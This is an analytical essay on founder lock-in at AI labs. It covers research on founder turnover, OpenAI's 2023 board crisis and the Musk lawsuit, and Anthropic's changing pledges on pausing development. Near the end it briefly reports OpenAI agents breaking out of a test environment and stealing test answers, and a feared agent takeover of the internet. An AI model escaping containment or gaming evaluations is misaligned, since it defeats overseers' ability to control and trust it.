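The most direct study, Kim and Kim's *Founder Turnover and Organizational Change* (2024), found that start-ups became less likely to change after losing a founder to an early death. One might expect the opposite, since the person most attached to the original idea had gone. The effect was stronger in recessions, when a company might most need to change.

The study used census records of 33,000 American start-ups from 1990 to 2015 and counted a company as having changed if it moved to a new industry or location, according to Rice Business' *Founder Turnover Can Leave Startups Stranded*. The size of the effect is uncertain. Rice Business reports a drop of about 24% in the chance of a major change after a founder leaves, while J. Daniel Kim, one of the two researchers, spoke of about 50% in Knowledge at Wharton's *What Happens to a Business When the Founder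 Leaves*. Companies that changed their line of business tended to do better, especially around recessions, according to MIT News's summary of a *Boston Globe* report. At least some of the changes that companies didn't make after losing a founder would therefore have been improvements.

Kim and Kim's explanation is that change takes authority. Somebody has to redirect money and people, and employees will accept that sooner from a founder than from a newcomer. On this account, a company can stay locked into a strategy because nobody has the standing to change it, even if nobody is defending the old plan. Moving to another state is a poor proxy for a change of strategy, though, and a company can also leave its industry without anyone there having revised a belief.

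The effect was weaker when the founder who died had long worked in the same industry, which suggests that experienced founders do more to keep a company on its existing course. Kim and Kim give the example of Tim Westergren, a musician who co-founded the internet radio company Pandora. He wanted listeners to discover little-known artists through its stations, and this mission seems to be why he refused for years to let them choose individual songs, even as Spotify won customers by allowing it.

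J. Daniel Kim also points out that established organisations seem to behave differently from start-ups, and that a new leader there often brings renewal. Fitzgerald's listed companies fit this, since they bought more businesses and borrowed more under a successor. But those are changes in how a company pursues its aims, and new managers may change its line of business less than one would think. Becker and Hvide describe a 2009 study of fast-growing companies between their first venture capital and their stock market listing. The companies often changed managers, but almost none changed their line of business. All of them eventually succeeded, so they had little reason to change it.

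### How fast a leader's ideas go out of date

Other researchers have studied how chief executives' performance changes over their tenure, whether or not they founded the company. In *How quickly do CEOs become obsolete?*, Henderson, Miller and Hambrick (2006) assume that chief executives start the job with a fairly fixed view of how the business works and change it little afterwards. They may get better at applying that view, but only if the industry changes slowly enough for what they learn to remain true.

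Henderson and colleagues compared 98 chief executives in the American branded food industry with 228 in computers. In food, companies did steadily better the longer their leader had served, and results declined only among the few who stayed beyond ten to fifteen years. In computers, companies did best at the start of a chief executive's tenure and steadily worse after that. The researchers presume that these leaders' views were going out of date faster than they could learn, but they didn't observe anyone's views. If a board hires a chief executive to rescue a struggling company, results may improve anyway, which would also make the early years look good.

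Guay, Taylor and Xiao (2014), in *Adapt or Perish*, reach a similar conclusion by studying dismissals. Boards often dismiss chief executives who were once successful, and the paper attributes some of these dismissals to industry changes the executives couldn't adapt to. However, Olson (2015), in *CEO-Firm Match Quality and Firm Performance*, found that share returns were higher under chief executives who went on to serve longer. This suggests that boards keep leaders who suit the company and that long service isn't usually a sign of entrenchment. The argument assumes that the board can dismiss the chief executive, which is usually harder when that person is a founder.

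A company probably can't count on good deputies to correct a founder's mistakes or out-of-date ideas. Howell, who also worked on the study of founders after listing, reports on more than 2,000 newly listed companies, about half of them run by founders. The structure of the senior team had a significant effect on performance under hired managers, but little or none under founders. Howell takes this to mean that founders rely on their own judgement whoever is on the team. It could also mean that founders pick teams that suit them, so differences in team structure matter less.

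### Founders with a cause

In almost all of this research, the founders wanted to build a successful business. The closest parallel to founders motivated by a belief about the world comes from early American magazines. In *Survival beyond succession?*, Haveman and Khaire (2004) followed 2,593 magazines founded in America between 1741 and 1860. They classed religious and social reform magazines, many of which campaigned against slavery or for a particular church, as strongly ideological, and medical, scientific and literary magazines as weakly ideological.

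Haveman and Khaire found that magazines were more likely to close after losing their founding editor, especially if they were strongly ideological. Their estimates imply that the loss slightly more than doubled the failure rate at weakly ideological magazines and raised it more than fivefold at strongly ideological ones. Losing the founding publisher, who handled money and printing, made no clear difference. Their explanation is that a zealous founder is hard to replace with someone equally zealous.

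These numbers should be treated with caution. A label in Haveman and Khaire's results table reverses the ideology scale, which would reverse the finding. This is probably a misprint, since their whole discussion assumes that higher scores mean stronger beliefs. Editors may also have left because their magazines were already failing. Haveman and Khaire rated whole categories of magazine by the wording of 120 prospectuses, so a lukewarm religious magazine counts as zealous. If the result is right, though, a strongly ideological organisation that loses its founder may be more likely to fail than to reconsider its beliefs.

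### From start-ups to frontier labs

Returns, survival and valuation don't measure harm to people who have no stake in the company. That omission is tolerable for most businesses, but such harm is what the founders of AI labs say they worry about most. Fahlenbrach found that founder-led companies spent up to 22% more on research and up to 38% more on buildings and equipment than other companies, with no sign that this hurt shareholders. A frontier lab that did the same would be racing harder. Its shareholders might do very well while everyone else took on more risk, and by these measures that would count as good leadership.

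The companies in these samples also differ from the labs in size and growth. The Norwegian start-ups had a handful of employees, and Fahlenbrach's companies were mostly decades old. None resembles a five-year-old company with $517 billion of computing contracts. Wasserman's trade-off, in which founders give up control to get money, also seems much weaker at the labs. Gloger found that professionally led start-ups generally raised more than founder-led ones, but that in AI the founder-led ones raised more. Investors who want a share of a leading lab may have to accept that its founder stays in charge.

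Findings about how people behave inside organisations are a safer guide than findings about share prices. *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention*, a 2026 working paper from the US Census Bureau, again uses founders' early deaths and reports that more employees leave after a founder dies. The effect is stronger in older and larger start-ups and among people who had worked with the founder for longer. A lab that removed its founder would probably lose some of the staff who know most about training large models. A board would have to weigh this even if it were sure the founder was wrong.

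Ewens and Marx found that replacing a founder helped less when the founder stayed on in another role, as Hassabis did when he became chair of Google DeepMind. They studied start-ups preparing for a sale or listing, so this is only weak evidence about frontier AI developers. But a successor may find it hard to question a strategy while the person who devised it is still at the company.

Whether the founder wants the change matters most. Kim and Kim's results suggest that a founder who has changed their mind can move a company more easily than a successor could, although Baron and colleagues' weaker evidence from Silicon Valley pointed to more resignations when the original chief executive changed how the company treated its staff. The results on experience are less encouraging for the labs, since Anthropic's founders had all worked at OpenAI and know the industry as well as anyone. Henderson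 and colleagues would expect a chief executive in such a fast-moving industry to have an outdated view of it after five years. Amodei had the standing to make Anthropic follow his call for a slower pace, but he kept its theory of change. A founder like that may be very good at changing how a lab pursues its founding thesis without helping it find out whether the thesis is wrong.

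## Why could OpenAI's board not change the company's course?

If a founder won't question the founding thesis, a board that can dismiss the founder might. OpenAI had such a board, which ran the company on behalf of a nonprofit. Most of its members had no financial stake, and no shareholders could vote them out. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman. By 22 November he was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board.

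Altman later said on a podcast that the board had the legal power to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", according to California Insider's account of the trial over Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The trial began in Oakland in April 2026, and most of the people involved in the firing testified under oath. They were far more specific than in 2023, but many had billions of dollars or their reputations at stake.

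### The dispute over control

The trial added details about the founders' 2017 dispute over Musk's demand for control of a for-profit company. Altman testified that when the other founders asked Musk what would happen to that control after his death, Musk replied that it might pass to his children (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Musk also tried repeatedly to have Tesla absorb OpenAI, which Sutskever said "would kill a dream", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

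Musk was suing Altman, and Sutskever owned about $7 billion of OpenAI shares, so neither was a neutral witness. But Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk at the time and later had four children with him, gave a compatible account. She testified that the founders spent weeks on ways to raise money, some of them crazy, and never agreed on one. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 7* quotes her describing how it ended in 2018 as a "weird halfway breakup". After Musk left, the others kept the nonprofit and went on looking for a way to bring in investors.

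In these accounts, the founders quarreled over who would control a much bigger computer and who would pay for it, but nobody proposed building less.

### A cap on profits

In March 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company underneath the nonprofit. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board governed the new company, and OpenAI told investors that its duty to the mission came before any duty to make a profit.

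OpenAI's stated reason was the cost of computing. Sutskever testified that donations had been a "reasonable success" but that OpenAI needed "a lot of dollars", and compared the effect of more computing power to the difference between an ant and a cat. Microsoft had been supplying cheap cloud computing. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* also reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company could not afford to continue "once the bill started going up", and that it was easier to invest in a company that might pay a return. Musk also considered investing but declined, though he said he was "supportive in spirit".

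The cap on investors' returns did not limit how much money OpenAI would need from them. In 2022 Nadella complained to colleagues that Microsoft would lose $4 billion on the partnership the following year, and that it made no sense to spend so much without "control of destiny". In early 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion and got greater rights to OpenAI's intellectual property in return. OpenAI's board approved the contract, and Zilis, by then a director, voted for it.

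That vote probably influenced the events of November more than anything the directors did that month. It gave Microsoft, the company's largest investor, much of what it would need to carry on without OpenAI. Nadella told an interviewer that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them". At the trial, he said that he had meant the technology, and that Microsoft would still have had a position in AI if OpenAI had collapsed.

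### Four votes out of six

At the start of 2023 OpenAI had nine directors, so it took five votes to remove Altman. Three directors left during the year, which reduced the number of votes needed to four. The six who remained were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo (who runs the website Quora), Helen Toner (a researcher at Georgetown University) and Tasha McCauley (a technology entrepreneur). Sutskever said under oath that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but had thought it was not feasible while most directors were obviously friendly with Altman.

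The majority was fragile. In October 2023 Toner had co-written a paper that mentioned criticism of OpenAI's safety measures, and Altman objected because a government agency was investigating the company. Sutskever testified that he had at one point supported asking Toner to leave the board. If an ally of Altman had taken her seat, the vote would have been three against three. This may help explain why the directors hurried.

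The board's legal position was strong. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, told the jury that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of a nonprofit board's most important responsibilities. He said the board may dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing the mission (Mendocino Voice, 2026). The directors didn't have to prove misconduct to anyone. They also chose their own successors, so an opponent could remove them only by persuading them to resign.

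In public they gave one reason, that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". They offered no examples. At the trial Toner supplied several:

- Altman did not give the board candid and complete information about the safety risks of OpenAI's products.
- Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, which the two companies had set up to review risky models, and OpenAI's directors found out afterwards.
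- Altman told the directors that a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need a safety review.

McCauley testified that Altman's behaviour had caused "repeated crisis events". Sutskever had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying".

The trial also showed how much of this evidence came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer. Sutskever said that most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from her, and that it hadn't occurred to him to speak to the other people whose experiences it described. He admitted that he had thought he knew what happened with GPT-4 Turbo but had only heard about it from Murati. She stood by her criticisms in her own testimony, so his reliance on her doesn't make the memo false, but the directors were less well prepared than one would expect from a 52-page memo.

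The directors wanted a chief executive they could supervise. They also worried about safety, and McCauley said the stakes were about to get much higher, but none of the reasons for removing Altman was that OpenAI was racing and ought to slow down. Murati called her own concerns "completely management related".

### Thursday to Saturday

On Thursday 16 November the four directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. They had kept their discussions from him because Sutskever thought Altman would find a way to stop them. On Friday they told Altman of his dismissal in a video call and published their one-sentence reason. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company the same day.

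The board did not consult Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, before firing Sam Altman. Microsoft's CEO, Satya Nadella, testified that the directors should have contacted the company, and called their handling of the firing "amateur city". According to The American Bazaar, within a day of the firing Microsoft had a backup plan to absorb OpenAI's leaders and much of its staff.

McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup." The directors then met the company's executives, who said that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that OpenAI's destruction would be consistent with the mission.

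Toner had a point, because the nonprofit's purpose was to benefit humanity, and a charity can sometimes serve its purpose best by closing a business. OpenAI had even promised in its Charter to stop competing under certain conditions. But employees who had just lost their chief executive, and might lose their jobs, wanted to know why destroying OpenAI would help anyone, and the directors gave no public answer.

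That weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever confirmed the talks at trial and said he was "not excited" about them. He had testified earlier that the other directors were a lot more supportive, Toner most of all, and that the talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Of the options considered that weekend, only the merger would have changed the race, because it would have removed a competitor. But the combined company would have stayed at the frontier, led by founders who believed a careful lab had to be there.

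### Sunday to Wednesday

On Sunday the directors repeated that dismissing Altman was "the only path to advance and defend the mission". Murati, their chosen successor to Altman, was already working against them. Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* recounts that she and Altman exchanged 78 text messages over 14 hours. Altman asked her whether D'Angelo knew that she had rehired him, and she said yes. At about 2.30 on Monday morning she told Altman that things looked "very bad" and that the directors wanted a new chief executive that night.

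The board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Shear had publicly argued for slower AI development, so his appointment could have begun a change of course. But he promptly wrote on X that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety, and that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for commercialising OpenAI's models.

On Monday 20 November, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft, with jobs for anyone at OpenAI who wanted to follow. Employees published a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. About 500 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed it that morning, and more than 750 eventually did. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, and said he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

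Many of the signatories also had money at stake. According to press reports at the time, the investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. If the company had fallen apart, employees would have lost the chance to sell.

On Tuesday Altman discussed a new board by text message with Nadella and two other Microsoft executives. GeekWire describes the messages, which became a trial exhibit. The executives considered more than a dozen candidates, and Nadella admitted objecting to two of them because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Altman then proposed D'Angelo, former US treasury secretary Larry Summers, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce. When one executive called Summers too risky, Altman replied, "it's bullshit but i want to save this," and asked whether they could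 live with it.

Nadella testified that the old board could have ignored these suggestions and, according to People Matters, denied demanding Altman's return. Fortune (2023) reported at the time that investors led by Microsoft were pushing for both a new board and Altman's reinstatement. Nadella may never have issued a demand, but Microsoft hardly needed to, because it had a job offer open to every OpenAI employee.

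OpenAI announced the agreement that night. The old directors got some concessions in return for resigning. D'Angelo kept a seat, Altman did not immediately return to the board, and the new directors commissioned an investigation.

### What the signatures meant

Two signatures suggest that the letter, though backed by 97% of the staff, did not reflect overwhelming confidence in Altman. Murati, who signed first, had supplied much of the evidence against him. Sutskever, the most surprising signer, had collected that evidence. At trial he still defended the basis for the board's decision and said he had signed only to keep the company from being destroyed.

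An employee who thought the directors were right would still have had reason to sign the letter. If most colleagues left for Microsoft, a job at OpenAI would be worth little, even if the next chief executive were honest. Signing also required almost no sacrifice, because employees were only threatening to leave, and nobody would have to move if the threat worked. The letter is therefore good evidence that staff wanted OpenAI to survive, but much weaker evidence of what they thought of Altman, and hardly any evidence of how fast they wanted to build AI.

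Competition made the threat more serious. On Monday, Murati asked Nadella for a public show of support, saying it was very important that "we don't lose researchers to Demis or Elon." Nadella had the same worry about Google and xAI. Without rivals ready to hire the staff, the directors could have waited a few weeks for tempers to cool.

### Could a better board have won?

One view is that the board had enough power and used it badly. Sutskever testified that his colleagues were inexperienced, rushed the process and accepted "legal advice that wasn't very good". They had no plan for winning over the staff and had not confirmed that Murati would support them. Toner complained that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". The criticism is fair, but the directors should have found out before Friday whether Murati would defend a decision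 that depended on her.

People who hold this view usually add that the directors should have published their reasons. That might have persuaded staff who knew nothing about the dispute, since they objected in their letter to "the process" of the dismissal. But Murati and Sutskever already knew the reasons better than anyone, and both later asked for Altman back. Publishing the evidence would also have exposed Murati as its main source and might have led to a lawsuit.

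Toner and McCauley argued more broadly, in a 2024 article for *The Economist* summarised by Fortune (2024), that nobody could trust an AI company to regulate itself. They had an obvious interest in blaming the system for their defeat, but the events support them in one important respect. The board controlled a legal entity that could lose its most valuable parts. The staff could quit, Microsoft owned the computers, and the 2023 contract gave Microsoft rights to the technology. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter on amoral drift called the staff and Microsoft superstakeholders.

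A different board might have succeeded, since Wasserman found that start-ups often replace their founders. But the directors who replace founders usually represent investors and can offer the company money, which OpenAI's directors could not. They could have secured Microsoft's consent in advance, but then Microsoft would have had a veto over the nonprofit. A reserve of cash and a second supplier of computing power would have made them more independent, but the company would have grown more slowly in the preceding years.

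Third, the directors may have been wrong about Altman. WilmerHale, the law firm that the new board hired, concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, told the jury that Altman had been "forthright" with him and the other directors.

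Taylor got his seat through Altman's return, so his praise proves little. Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Murati all testified to problems with Altman's honesty, and two of them had signed the letter that helped bring him back. Zilis, who considered Altman a friend, said she was uneasy when OpenAI considered a large energy contract with Helion, a fusion company in which he and Brockman had invested. The two men had disclosed their interest and did not vote on the deal, but she thought it was "super out of left field".

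The directors probably had good enough grounds to lose confidence in Altman, but that does not settle whether dismissing him was wise. They should have considered what would happen next, and they apparently expected the staff to take it calmly. Sutskever said that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". Poor execution best explains why the board lost so quickly. Its dependence on Microsoft and the staff left it little room for error, and would have made even a well-run dismissal damaging.

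### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk had lost his own fight for control of OpenAI in 2018. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman for unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, which means using charitable donations for something other than their intended purpose. He said they had built a business for themselves with the $38 million he had donated. He also accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting the breach. He wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, and he demanded money for the nonprofit, reported as either $134 billion or $150 billion.

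On 18 May 2026 a jury of nine took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the case, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Fortune (2026) reports that the judge hinted an appeal would have poor prospects, because whether Musk had sued in time was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer.

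Musk was right that the court had not ruled on his main accusation. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) notes that the jurors answered only the questions about timing. They did not decide whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust or whether the for-profit company had violated one. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* adds that they did not decide the claim against Microsoft, or OpenAI's defence that Musk had behaved badly by trying to hire away its staff. The judge also excluded most evidence about OpenAI's 2025 restructuring because it happened after Musk sued. The verdict therefore does not establish whether OpenAI kept to its mission.

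The evidence for a broken promise was weaker than Musk's public statements implied. Zilis conceded that she knew of no promise that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit or have no for-profit subsidiary, and Sutskever said much the same. But a nonprofit's duties to its mission don't depend on what it promised one donor. Schizer testified that OpenAI's nonprofit had given up significant value in its deals with Microsoft without properly checking what it received in return. He assumed that Musk's lawyers would prove their version of the facts, and he had earned at least $300,000 from the case.

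OpenAI's lawyer replied that the nonprofit's stake was now worth about $200 billion, and asked Schizer to name any part of the mission the nonprofit could not afford. That is a good answer to the claim that the charity was robbed, but it does little to address the worry that the charity has lost control of the technology, because the stake is valuable only as long as the business does well.

A ruling on the merits would not have settled whether OpenAI should be racing. Musk complained about who controlled and profited from the company, and he had his own frontier lab. OpenAI's lawyers relied on the founding thesis in court, defending the restructuring as necessary to compete with Google DeepMind. The clearest challenge to that thesis came from Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until 2024. When OpenAI's lawyer asked her about the need for massive computing power, she agreed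 that commercial products required it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

### New legal forms, same race

OpenAI changed its legal form again in 2025, when it turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. Such frequent changes make OpenAI flexible in the ordinary sense, but the founders' reason for them was still that OpenAI had to be at the frontier.

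The relevant evidence had changed by 2023, so OpenAI meets the first part of the test for lock-in. Google was no longer likely to control AI alone, and, according to Hao, OpenAI's releases had helped bring in more competitors. OpenAI also meets the second part, because it did not respond to these changes by accepting a weaker competitive position. Its safety teams and review board may have made individual releases safer, but they did not change its aim of leading.

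Incentives don't explain OpenAI's early years, when Sutskever turned down $6 million a year from Google to join a nonprofit with nothing to sell. They explain a great deal about why OpenAI carried on in November 2023, since any company with an $86 billion valuation and one dominant supplier would have found it hard to change direction. But OpenAI had become dependent on that supplier, Microsoft, because its founders thought they needed the biggest computer. The founding thesis is therefore part of the explanation, though by 2023 OpenAI would probably have stayed in the race even if everyone there had stopped believing the thesis.

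The five days in November are weaker evidence of lock-in than people often assume, because the directors never told the company to slow down. They might have learned more from a smaller order, such as telling Altman to withdraw GPT-4 Turbo until the Deployment Safety Board had reviewed it. He would have had to obey or openly defy them on a question of safety. Employees would then have had to decide what they thought about caution, without also facing the loss of their chief executive and perhaps their shares.

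## Has Anthropic changed its founding strategy?

OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive but never told the company to slow down, whereas Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, ordered a slowdown himself. On 30 November 2026 he announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next generation of models from November to January. No promise required the delay, because nine months earlier the company had withdrawn its published commitment to pause if its models outran its safety measures.

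### A disputed promise to stay behind

Anthropic said in *Core views* that it generally held back research that would make models more capable. Some people who worked on AI safety also believed, from conversations with Anthropic's leaders, that the company would keep its products level with the best public models or slightly behind. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024 and reported that the largest version beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on most standard tests, these people accused it of breaking its word. But Anthropic had never published a promise not to lead, and outsiders can't determine what its founders said in private.

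A promise to stay behind would have fitted badly with the race to the top, which Amodei says works best when the company is leading. In November he conceded that "being ahead also accelerates the field" and, in a footnote, that a company can still raise standards to some extent when it isn't leading. Mowshowitz emphasizes this concession. If a company in second place can also raise standards, Anthropic could give up some influence over its rivals in return for a slower race. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much of the influence and how much of the acceleration come from being first, and Amodei doesn't estimate either.

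Amodei's evidence for the influence comes from recruiting. He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he says, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, but Amodei benefits if people believe it, and he doesn't name any practice or company. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but worries that applicants who want to seem a good fit for Anthropic may praise practices they don't care about, which would give rivals a false idea of what recruits want.

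### The promise to pause

Anthropic made its first formal commitment about pace in September 2023, in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into "AI Safety Levels" by how dangerous their abilities were and set safety and security measures for each level. Anthropic had to repeat its tests whenever the effective computing power behind its models grew fourfold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company would pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next level before the measures for that level were ready.

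*Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an early defence of such policies, argues that they make a pause more likely when a company can't put protections in place fast enough, but that voluntary promises can't replace regulation. Sceptics doubted that the promise would ever stop anything, because Anthropic had written the checklist itself and a rich company could complete most of the items and carry on. Anthropic never announced a pause under the policy. This is consistent with the sceptics' view, but Anthropic may instead have got its safeguards ready in time.

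It is also unclear whether Anthropic had promised to pause alone. Holden Karnofsky, who works there, wrote in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He admitted that readers could easily have got the impression that the company was, in his words, "binding ourselves to the mast".

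A LessWrong commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quoted an earlier description of such commitments: "if needed, we will delay AI deployment and/or development". The commenter granted that this did not mention pausing unilaterally, but said it would be odd to add "unless other groups are not also delaying".

The policy's 2023 wording supports the commenter. It made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception to cover an ordinary competitor that passed a dangerous threshold without adequate safeguards. Someone who read only the 2023 version had good reason to think a pause would not depend on OpenAI.

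### Why Anthropic dropped it

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without the promise. Anthropic explained that the industry had not reached the consensus on risk that the company had hoped for (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the company wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Quartz, Anthropic also blamed a political climate that had come to value national competitiveness over precaution.

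The company offered more disclosure in place of the pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review of those reports. It also has a chapter of recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix on "Commitments Related to Competitors". TIME reported that Anthropic now promised a delay only if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

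The reasoning follows from the founding thesis. Anthropic would have lost its place at the frontier if it had paused for long enough to matter, so the thesis and the promise to pause were always likely to conflict unless rivals paused too. In that sense, Anthropic's decision in February put its strategy ahead of a commitment that had never fitted it.

The evidence for the change was more mixed than Anthropic's explanation suggests. Other labs had adopted similar frameworks, and GovAI says these became a foundation for frontier AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. This is the best example so far of others following Anthropic's lead. OpenAI has also promised to pause development if a model reaches the "critical" tier of risk in its safety policies, and to resume only with stronger controls, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*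 (Nolan, 2026).

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than two decades, as saying he would "probably feel pretty betrayed" if he had ever believed in the policy. A reader of the paper asked in reply where he had called the policy empty beforehand. Others had trusted it, and some may have joined Anthropic partly for that reason.

Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* three times in the policy's first 29 months and then five times between February and July 2026, according to the changelog in the July 2026 edition. One would expect a company that is learning quickly to revise its policy often, but frequent revision also means that outsiders can't rely on any particular sentence in it for long.

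### A call for brakes

In June 2026 Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, and Marina Favaro, who leads its research institute, wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI. Clark told CNN that AI was a car with a gas pedal and no brake. Clark and Favaro cited evidence from inside Anthropic, where Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its own software. Engineers were adding eight times as much code per day as two years before. In a survey of 130 employees, the median respondent estimated that AI had roughly quadrupled their output.

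The two wanted several well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others had stopped. They did not propose that Anthropic pause first because, according to Quartz, they argued that a pause by one lab would change who led the field without giving society a chance to deliberate. They acknowledged that a verified joint pause would be difficult, since "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos". Given these conditions, Anthropic can sincerely support a pause for years without ever having to pause. It had also just raised $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation, and had confidentially filed to go public that same week.

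Amodei's views on legislation moved further. In January he wanted to start with disclosure rules and go beyond them only with stronger evidence of danger. By June he was arguing that the government should be able to stop dangerous systems, according to the headline of Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from the same month, he called for regular risk reports and at least one independent evaluator for each frontier developer. He noted that California and New York already required companies to publish their safety frameworks and test results.

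On 28 July employees of several labs published the letter "Pacing the Frontier", to which Steven Sinofsky replied that the companies could just stop. It had 1,134 signatures that day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*. Anthropic employees accounted for 533 signatures (47%), compared with 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September.

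The statement had more than 1,200 signatures within a day, according to Nolan. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would need, but they did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". The statement shows that many staff, nearly half of them at Anthropic, wanted a way to slow down later, but not how many would have accepted a delay to their own company's next model.

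### What changed Amodei's mind

Amodei went further on 12 September, writing in the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry had to slow down now. He cited AI's faster progress since about the summer and the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and stole the answers to the test they were taking. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet, and noted that milder incidents had happened at Anthropic too.

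He also explained why he had not wanted a pause in 2023. His main reason was that he thought the extra time would have been useless, not that rivals would have kept going. The models of 2023 could not deceive people or act on their own well enough for researchers to study how they went wrong, and he compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", so he thought an extra year or two before critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

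This is a real change of belief, and Amodei does not discuss what it means for Anthropic's original case for working at the frontier, which was that safety researchers needed models advanced enough to show the dangerous behaviour. If existing models give those researchers almost endless work, they need the next one much less than they did in 2023. Amodei could reply that more capable models will fail in new ways, or that rivals and governments listen only to a company with the best models. The second reply would make the case for the frontier depend mostly on influence, for which the evidence is weaker.

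His plan had three steps. First, Anthropic would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which it committed to do on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, which would require government support. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The first step would make it easier to verify a slowdown, but only the second and third would limit the pace of development.

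### Replies from rivals and from Washington

Altman wrote the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and promised to admit outside evaluators as well. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes both and points out that Anthropic rents a lot of data centre capacity from Musk. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also agreed within hours, but that Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed.

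President Trump's administration rejected the appeal and, according to Parekh, "called it a hoax", but later took up parts of the plan. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended steps on evaluators similar to those he had proposed, and that the White House moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

Altman's promise is some of the best evidence for the race to the top, because a direct competitor matched a specific practice within hours of Anthropic announcing it. The evidence is weaker because Altman had other reasons to make the promise. OpenAI's own agents had caused the incident, and senators were already asking about it.

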